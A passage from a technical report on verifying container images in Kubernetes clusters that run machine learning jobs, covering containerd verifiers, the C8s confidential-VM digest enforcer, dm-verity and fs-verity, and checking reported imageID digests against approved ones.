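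The verifier programs run when containerd pulls an image. The documentation describes no second check when containerd creates a container, so under the IfNotPresent pull policy, containerd uses an image already on the node without checking it. A false local tag, like the ones CVE-2026-50195 made possible, would therefore get past a verifier.

#### Whether the programs run at all

For some time, Kubernetes users couldn't use verifiers, which are part of a newer containerd component called the transfer service. Version 2.0 of containerd didn't yet use that service for Kubernetes (Karp, 2024, *containerd 2.0 kubecon na 2024*). Version 2.1 made it the default for Kubernetes pulls in May 2025. *hello containerd 2.1* (Karp, 2025) says the change "lays the groundwork" for verifiers in Kubernetes, which doesn't confirm that they work there.

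The caution seems justified, because containerd can return to the old method without the administrator choosing it. containerd's *CRI Plugin Config Guide* lists seven settings that cause this. Three are old ways of configuring registries and mirrors. A fourth is the limit on simultaneous downloads, if the administrator changes it from its default of 3 in the old location. A fifth passes image details to lazy-loading add-ons.

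According to slides on Speaker Deck about containerd 2.0, the old kind of pull does not support verifiers. Together, these sources suggest that an administrator who raises the download limit to fetch large GPU images faster could switch off image verification. containerd logs a warning about the setting, but the warning may not mention verifiers.

To test whether containerd runs the verifiers, an administrator can take a spare node, install a verifier that always exits with code 1, and start a pod whose image the node doesn't have. If the pod starts, containerd isn't running the verifiers. The test is worth repeating after every change to containerd's configuration.

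Talos Linux, the node operating system from Sidero Labs, puts an ordered list of rules in the node's configuration. Each rule has a pattern for image names and can skip verification, refuse the image or require a signature. The first matching rule applies, so a rule that skips verification for everything from registry.example would override a stricter rule for registry.example/lab further down the list.

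### A list of allowed digests

A list of digests is narrower than a signature rule, which accepts every image that the right person has signed, including old ones. If the node checks each container's image digest against the list just before creating the container, the check also covers images already on the disk and containers that restart in place.

*C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a system that works this way. The system, from the company Confidential.ai, runs Kubernetes workloads in confidential virtual machines. The processor encrypts each machine's memory so that the cloud provider can't read it. At launch, the processor also computes a measurement, which is a hash of the software the machine starts with, and can sign a report that contains it. A customer who knows the expected measurement can use the report to check that the machine started with the expected software.

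C8s assumes that an attacker may control the API server, the scheduler and every other central part of Kubernetes. An admission controller cannot protect against such an attacker, who could turn it off.

#### The enforcer on the node

In one arrangement, the whole node is a confidential virtual machine. A program on it, the enforcer, uses containerd's Node Resource Interface, which lets add-ons step in when the runtime creates a container. An image gets through in five steps:

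1. A build system that itself runs in a measured environment produces the image and records its digest.
2. The operator adds the digest to a list and signs the list.
3. A central service, also in a confidential virtual machine, signs the resulting document and distributes it to the nodes.
4. When the runtime is about to create a container, the enforcer reads the image's digest and looks for it in the node's copy of the document.
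5. If the digest isn't there, the container doesn't start.

A node may run an image *i* if and only if *d*(*i*) is in the list L, regardless of who resolved the tag, when, or through which mirror. The lookup is local, so it adds little to the start time and works while the central service is down.

The condition is only as reliable as the digest in step 4. If the enforcer read that digest from the image name, a false entry in the node's table could mislead the enforcer. Using the digest of the stored manifest would be safer. The list must also contain the kind of digest that the runtime reports, which for an image built for several architectures could be the digest of the index or of a single manifest.

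The list also controls access to secrets. For example, a pod receives the key to encrypted model weights only if the machine's measurement is approved, the image's digest is in the signed document, and a rule allows that machine and image to have the key. An attacker who started another image would still not get the key.

Asad and colleagues count operators with privileged access as untrusted, yet an operator signs the list of approved images, and whoever holds that signing key can approve any image. Customers can ask the central service which list it is enforcing, but it returns only the current and previous versions. An operator could add a malicious image, run it, and then publish two more versions without it, and the service would no longer show that the image had been on the list. The paper leaves a full history for future work.

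#### Three ways to tie an image to a pod

By default, C8s gives each pod its own confidential virtual machine instead. The pod pulls its image after the machine has started, so the measurement doesn't cover the image, and the host can't see the pull. The check has to move inside the machine. C8s offers three ways to do this, which a customer can also combine:

| Method | What the measurement covers | What a valid report shows | Main cost |
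|---|---|---|---|
| Measured list | A list of allowed digests | The pod can run only images on the list | A new configuration and measurement for every change to the list |
| Customer's signing key | The customer's public key | The pod can run only images the customer has signed | The customer has to protect the key and sign every image |
| Encrypted image | The software allowed to receive the decryption key | An unapproved machine can't read the image | A key service has to release the key when the pod starts |

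The measured list gives the strongest guarantee. If *q* is the measurement,

*q* = hash(boot software, L)

and anyone who knows L can compute the expected *q* in advance. Adding a digest to L changes *q*, so every party that checks reports has to learn the new value. For a training job that uses one image for a month, this is a small burden. Asad and colleagues say that it scales poorly with many short-lived workloads.

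When the measurement includes a signing key K, it becomes hash(boot software, K) and stays the same when the customer signs a new image. C8s uses this method by default for platforms with many customers. As with any signature rule, old images with known flaws still pass. Replacing a leaked key changes the measurement, so the method takes the most work in a rare emergency.

Encryption keeps the image secret from machines that shouldn't have it but, according to the paper, doesn't prove which image is running. A company that wants to hide its training code would use encryption alongside one of the other two methods.

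#### What confidential machines cost

On a confidential node, pods take about as long to start as usual, and several can share a GPU. The operations team has one new node image and one list to maintain. Giving each pod a separate machine means every start has to wait for a boot, or tens of seconds if a cloud provider has to create the machine. Each machine also needs a few hundred megabytes of memory before the workload begins, and its GPUs can't be shared with another pod. These are rough figures from the company that develops the system. Based on them, confidential nodes are the better choice for large training jobs, and the paper also recommends them for those jobs where a single customer uses the nodes.

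Both arrangements slow down updates, because a team that fixes a bug at night can't start the new image until someone has approved or signed its digest. Removing a digest from the list also has a stronger effect than it does when images are checked only at admission. On a confidential node, the next restart in place would fail, because the enforcer checks every new container. That is the desired result for a malicious image, but removing a digest too early could stop a legitimate job in its third week.

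Anyone using C8s must still trust the makers of the processors and whoever has physical access to them. Researchers have broken current designs by tampering with the hardware, in attacks called BadRAM, Battering RAM and TEE.Fail. Someone who gains root access inside a confidential node, for example through a flaw in its kernel, could switch off the enforcer after the measurement. An attacker can also exploit a bug in an approved program, as on any other node.

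### File systems that check every read

The checks described so far all end before the program starts. If a person or a faulty disk changes an unpacked file afterwards, the digest still looks right. Linux has features that check data each time it is read from the disk.

dm-verity protects a whole read-only volume. It divides the volume into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and arranges their hashes in a tree. In simplified form,

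*h*(1, *j*) = H(block *j*)

*h*(*k* + 1, *j*) = H(the *j*th group of 128 hashes from level *k*)

until a single hash is left, the root hash *r*. The groups have 128 members because a block has room for 128 hashes of 32 bytes. A 20-gigabyte layer has about 4.9 million blocks, so the levels of its tree take up 38,147 blocks, 299 blocks, 3 blocks and 1 block. Together that's about 157 megabytes, or 0.8% of the layer.

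When a program reads a block, the kernel hashes it and follows the tree up to *r*. It keeps in memory the parts of the tree it has already checked, so most reads need only one or two hashes. If a byte has changed, the program gets a read error instead of the altered data.

fs-verity does the same for single files. It protects a file's contents but not its name, its permissions or the list of files in a directory, so an attacker could swap two valid files. composefs fills this gap with a small, separately verified file system image that lists every name, its permissions and the fs-verity hash of its contents. Two container images that contain the same file can share one copy of it.

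#### Support in container software

containerd's support grew out of the EROFS layer format, which arrived in version 2.1. The notes copied by Debian list improvements to it in version 2.2, and containerd added dm-verity to it in 2026, apparently in version 2.3. containerd's default is still a different format, overlayfs, so a cluster gets no protection of this kind unless an administrator chooses EROFS and turns it on. The storage library that CRI-O shares with Podman has had an experimental option for composefs.

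The most important thing to find out about any such set-up is where *r* comes from. If the publisher puts it in the manifest, the image's digest covers it, and the chain runs unbroken from the job file to every block the program reads:

*d* = H(M), where M contains *r*, and *r* covers every block

If the node computes *r* itself after unpacking, the tree can only be used to detect changes made since then, not errors already in the layer. The node must also read and hash the whole layer to compute the tree, which delays the first start of a large image. A publisher can do this once for everyone.

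#### Kernel rules

A root user can get around dm-verity by mounting a different volume over the protected one. To prevent this, the kernel has to refuse to run code from unverified sources. Linux 6.12 added Integrity Policy Enforcement, whose rules can allow a program to run only if its file comes from a dm-verity volume with an approved root hash or signature. The older Integrity Measurement Architecture can require a signature or hash on each file.

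These rules fit a fixed set of compiled programs better than machine learning jobs. The kernel checks files that it runs or loads as machine code, but the Python interpreter reads a script as text. Someone could therefore put a modified train.py in a writable directory and run it with a valid copy of Python. Recent kernels let an interpreter check whether a script is allowed to run, but this works only if the interpreter makes the check and acts on the result.

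Strict rules can also block legitimate work. During training, PyTorch's compiler writes new machine code to a temporary directory and then loads it, which such a rule forbids. NVIDIA's driver libraries come from the node, so they would need to be on a verified volume too. An administrator would have to make exceptions for both, and an exception for a writable directory gives an attacker somewhere to put code.

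### Many checks or one

The designs differ in which of the earlier causes they catch:

| Cause of the wrong image | Signature rule in the runtime | Digest list at container creation | Verified file system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with a stolen registry password | Stops unsigned images | Stops unlisted images | No effect |
| Operator of a registry or mirror | Stops unsigned images, may pass an old signed one | Stops unlisted images | No effect |
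| Another user's copy on the node | Only if the runtime checks again at creation | Stops unlisted images | No effect |
| Publisher who moves a tag by mistake | Passes if signed | Stops unlisted images | No effect |
| Root user on the node | No effect | No effect, unless a confidential machine shuts them out | Stops changed files if the kernel also enforces the rules |

The usual objection to checking images on the node is that a single check at admission is much easier to run. The Kubernetes article acknowledges this and calls simplicity a key benefit of admission controllers. An administrator changes one policy on the controller, and it applies to the next request. Checking on the node requires a copy of the policy on every node, so in a cluster of 500 nodes, a pod can land on one that missed an update.

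DISA's *Red Hat OpenShift Container Platform 4.x Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2025), the US military's security checklist for OpenShift, shows what checking the policy involves. The auditor runs a command that opens a session on each node in turn and prints its policy.json, and records a finding if the default isn't "reject".

Users also learn about a problem later when the check happens on the node. A controller rejects a bad job at submission, with a message to the person who submitted it, while a node rejects it after the scheduler has assigned GPUs. If one of eight workers fails with SignatureValidationFailed because its node has an outdated key, the other seven hold their GPUs while they wait.

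OpenShift shows that software can handle most of the distribution of policies to nodes, but the nodes' checks then depend on the control plane, which weakens the original argument for checking there. The policies are objects in the API server, so an attacker who controls it can change them, and the Machine Config Operator will write the weaker rules to every node. The nodes still check the digest they are about to pull, so moved tags and mirrors are no longer a problem. C8s avoids the dependence on the control plane by having the nodes accept only a signed list, but someone has to guard the signing key and use it for every new image.

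## Finding out which image ran

Many clusters don't check images on their nodes, and in those that do, a configuration mistake can switch the check off. An administrator can still find out afterwards which image a container started from, because Kubernetes publishes an identifier for it. The administrator can compare this identifier with the approved digest, but the two can differ even when the right image is running.

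### What Kubernetes reports

A pod object has a spec, which describes what the user or an admission controller asked for, and a status, which describes what the node reports. For one training worker, the relevant lines of the status might be:

```
image: registry.example/lab/train:v1.2
imageID: registry.example/lab/train@sha256:4f1c…
```

According to *V1ContainerStatus.md*, Debian's copy of these field definitions, either value may differ from the spec because the runtime may have resolved the name. A node can also store one image under several tags, so the image field may show a tag that isn't in the job file.

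Both values come from the container runtime, which exchanges messages with the kubelet through a standard set of calls, the Container Runtime Interface (CRI):

1. The runtime pulls the image and records an ID, a list of tags and a list of digests for it. docs.rs' *Struct Image* describes the last list as the digests "by which this image is known", so one image can have several.
2. To make an entry in the list of digests, containerd joins the repository name, an "@" sign and the digest. If the name already contains a digest, containerd uses the name as it stands, as the version 1.7 code in containerd's *helpers.go* shows.
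3. When the kubelet asks about a container, the runtime returns a name and normally one of these digest entries. The kubelet puts them in the pod's status as image and imageID.

Each node's status also lists images on its disk, and the scheduler uses this list to favor nodes that already have the image it needs. In an example from CRI-O, a node pulls a test image by the tag latest, the publisher moves the tag to a new image, and the node pulls by that tag again. The node then has both images, with the new one listed under the tag and the old one only under its digest.

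This list can show that a suspicious image reached a node, but not that a container ran it. An image missing from the list may still have run there, because the kubelet reports a limited number of images (50 by default) and deletes unused ones when the disk fills up.

### One image, several digests

Suppose a reviewer approved the index digest *x*, which covers the x86 manifest M and the Arm manifest N. An x86 worker running exactly the right image might report any of these values:

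| Reported value | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| *x* | The index |
| *m* | The x86 manifest |
| *c* | The configuration of the x86 image |
| Some other digest | The same image in another manifest format |

An example in CRI-O's documentation probably involves the first two. A node lists one image, pause:3.2, under two digests, one starting with 4a1c4b21 and the other with 927d9819. But crictl, a command-line tool for inspecting the runtime, prints only the first. Someone who had approved the second would see a mismatch even though nothing was wrong.

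Configuration digests cause confusion because runtimes often use them as internal image IDs. In January 2024, a test build of OpenShift 4.15 began to show a bare string of letters and digits in the imageID field. Red Hat's *Pod status imageID field no longer contains the resolved image* reports that this broke a Quay registry security tool, which needed the digest. Red Hat closed the report as "Not a Bug".

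Red Hat's *Expose digest of the image executed in a Pod* traces the string to a change in CRI-O, which had started to report its internal ID for the image. If the pod named its image by tag, the user could no longer tell from the pod which digest had run. CRI-O later reverted the change. The kubelet needs an ID to work out which images it can delete, so Red Hat's *Enhance CRI to fix kubelet image garbage collection* describes an extension that carries both the ID and the digest. The kubelet puts the digest in the pod's status.

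Kubernetes' own test of the imageID field (2016) allows either form. It starts a pod from an image pinned by digest, then accepts an imageID that equals the requested name or contains any 64 consecutive hexadecimal digits, so a runtime that reported the wrong digest would pass.

Old records may use another form. Zhang (2016) describes a change in OpenShift that added the prefix "docker-pullable://" to the field so users could find the running image in its registry. For anyone collecting these values from different systems, OpenTelemetry's *Container*, part of a shared vocabulary for monitoring data, recommends the manifest digest because image IDs can vary between runtimes.

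#### A repository the user never named

The repository shown before the "@" sign in imageID is less reliable than the digest after it. In Red Hat's bug report *Container imageID contains unexpected registry* (OCPBUGS-8428), a user copied a Red Hat base image to a personal repository on quay.io and loaded that copy onto every node. The user then started a pod that specified the original image on registry.redhat.io by digest. The pod's status showed the right digest but listed the quay.io repository.

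Red Hat also closed this report as "Not a Bug", and the digest did confirm that the requested image had run. But the user wanted to record where the images in a build came from, and to check later that every repository was reputable. The repository in imageID can't be used for that, because it may only be the name the node already had for the same bytes.

The problem was still there in OpenShift 4.21. Red Hat's bug report *imageID communicated by cri-o points at different registry for duplicates* (OCPBUGS-69675) describes a node that had pulled identical images from two registries, with no mirrors involved, and reported the registry that the pod had not named. This affected KubeVirt, which runs virtual machines inside pods. When KubeVirt moves a virtual machine to another node, it uses imageID to request exactly the same image, in case the tag now points to a different one. If imageID names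 the wrong registry, the new node may look for the image somewhere it can't reach. Red Hat lists the bug as unresolved.

#### Two manifests in one record

An older bug affected the digest itself. Two manifests can share one configuration, for example if someone compresses the same layers differently. The storage library used by CRI-O treated such images as the same image and kept only the last manifest it had read.

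A pod that specified the earlier manifest by digest could then fail with the message "Manifest does not match provided manifest digest". In the discussion of jiang's *ImageStatus request got "Manifest does not match provided manifest"* (2019), one developer described working around the bug by keeping new pods off the node, deleting the affected pods and then removing every image. A pod that specified its image by tag could presumably have run while its node reported the other manifest's digest. Red Hat fixed the bug in OpenShift 4.1 in June 2019 by making the library record each manifest separately.

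### Image volumes

A container's imageID doesn't identify an image mounted as a volume. A pod's status could therefore show an approved digest for its training program while the program loads model weights from an image whose digest appears nowhere in that status.

The Kubernetes enhancement proposal *KEP-5365* (2025) adds the missing digest for volume images. The runtime passes the digest to the kubelet, which publishes it in the field `volumeStatus.image.imageRef` under the container's volume mounts. *KEP-5365* says containerd and CRI-O both supply the digest. If a runtime doesn't, the kubelet leaves the field out, so a missing digest isn't a sign of tampering. *KEP-5365* also says a bug in the runtime could put a wrong digest there.

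The Kubernetes list of optional features gives 1.35 as the version that introduced the field, while the proposal gives 1.36. The proposal is more likely to be right. Holder (2025), in *Exception Request for KEP-5365*, asked for two extra days to get the nearly finished code into 1.35, but the release team refused and recommended 1.36. The feature is off by default up to version 1.37, and the plan in the proposal is to turn it on by default in 1.38.

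On a cluster without the field, a team can name volume images by digest in the pod spec. The spec then records which image the node should have mounted, but not whether the node mounted it.

### Comparing the reported digest with the approved one

The comparison works if the team records every digest that can legitimately stand for the approved image. If *e* is the digest of the Arm configuration, the acceptable values for the two processor types are

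A(x86) = {*x*, *m*, *c*}

A(Arm) = {*x*, *n*, *e*}

A worker passes if the digest it reports is in the set for its node's processor type. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Record the approved image.** When the reviewer approves *x*, a program downloads the index and its manifests by digest. It saves these documents, the digests of the configurations they list, and the processor type for each manifest.
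2. **Read the reports.** The program collects the imageID of every container in the job's pods. Kubernetes keeps separate status lists for init containers, ordinary containers and the temporary containers that users add for debugging, so the program has to read all three. It also reads the digests of image volumes where they are available.
3. **Extract the digest.** The program removes any prefix and repository name, and treats a bare string of 64 hexadecimal digits as a SHA-256 digest. If the field is empty, the program waits and reads it again.
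4. **Compare.** The program looks for the digest in the set for that processor type and raises an alarm on any other value. It also raises one if a running container's imageID stays empty.
5. **Keep the result.** The program stores the pod's unique ID, the container's ID, the node, the time, the original imageID and the matching manifest somewhere outside the cluster.

*Containers with empty "imageID" field points to wrong images* (Freiberger, 2017) describes a management tool that showed the wrong image for containers that hadn't started yet and so had an empty `imageID`.

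Suppose a job has four x86 workers and four Arm workers, with different runtime versions on the nodes so that several forms of imageID appear at once:

| Worker | Processor | Reported imageID | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | x86 | registry.example/lab/train@*x* | Match |
| 4 | x86 | *c*, with no repository | Match |
| 5 and 6 | Arm | registry.example/lab/train@*n* | Match |
| 7 | Arm | other.example/train@*n* | Match, with an unexpected repository |
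| 8 | Arm | registry.example/lab/train@*y* | Alarm |

A script that compared each imageID with the full approved name, registry.example/lab/train@*x*, would accept three workers and raise five alarms, four of them false. On a job with hundreds of workers, people would soon ignore the alarms. Using the sets instead leaves one alarm, which someone can investigate.

An alarm would also be justified if an Arm node reported *m*. The approved index includes that digest, but the node should have picked N. The node may have reported the wrong digest, or it may be running the x86 image through emulation.

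For worker 8, the investigator should first download the manifest behind *y*, because the registry may delete it later. If the manifest lists configuration *e*, *y* is only another manifest for the approved Arm image, and the team can add it to the record. If it lists a different configuration, the investigator has to compare the uncompressed layers and the settings, because the image may still be harmless, for example if a tool has converted it to another format. Until that's done, it is safer to stop the worker and assume it exposed any passwords it could read.

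#### Searching old records after an attack

The stored results help when a publisher announces an attack weeks later. After the KICS incident, a team that had recorded only the tag v2.1.20 couldn't tell whether it had run the malicious image, because the tag pointed to that image for 28 minutes and to a clean one before and after. A team that had stored digests could search them for the malicious digests that Docker and Checkmarx published.

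Docker's list covers only indexes and manifests, so a record with only a configuration digest would match nothing on the list, even if the record came from the malicious image. The program should therefore look up and save the manifest for unapproved images as well, while the registry still has it.

### What the comparison can miss

A mismatch appears only after the container has started. Malware that steals credentials may need just a few seconds, so the alarm can limit the damage but not prevent it.

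The program can also miss a container completely. The pod's status keeps some details of a container's previous run, such as its exit code, but not its imageID. When a container restarts in place, the new value replaces the old one, and when someone deletes the pod, its status disappears. If a program reads the status every *P* seconds and a value is visible for *v* seconds, the chance of seeing it is

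*v*/*P*, for *v* less than *P*

Reading a pod's status once a minute gives a one in three chance of catching a value that is visible for 20 seconds. Watching the API server for changes is better, but the kubelet may still combine several quick changes into one update. According to the Kubernetes project, a pod's status can also lag behind the real state, especially if the node has lost contact with the control plane. A container that someone starts directly through the runtime, without Kubernetes, has no pod status.

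The digest in the report is a stored value. In the containerd 1.7 code, the function that sorts an image's stored names into tags and digests copies the digest from the name without hashing anything. If a false entry in the node's table gave image B a name containing image A's digest, the node could report A's digest for B. Editing the unpacked files would also leave the reported digest unchanged.

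The procedure should catch many attacks that change only a tag. For example, in an attack through the containerd flaw CVE-2026-50195, the victim's pod would presumably have reported the malicious image's digest.

Comparing the digest a node reports with the approved ones can't catch an attacker with root access to that node, because the attacker controls the kubelet and the runtime and can make them report any approved digest. A report signed by the processor of a confidential virtual machine is stronger evidence, because root access to the host isn't enough to forge it.
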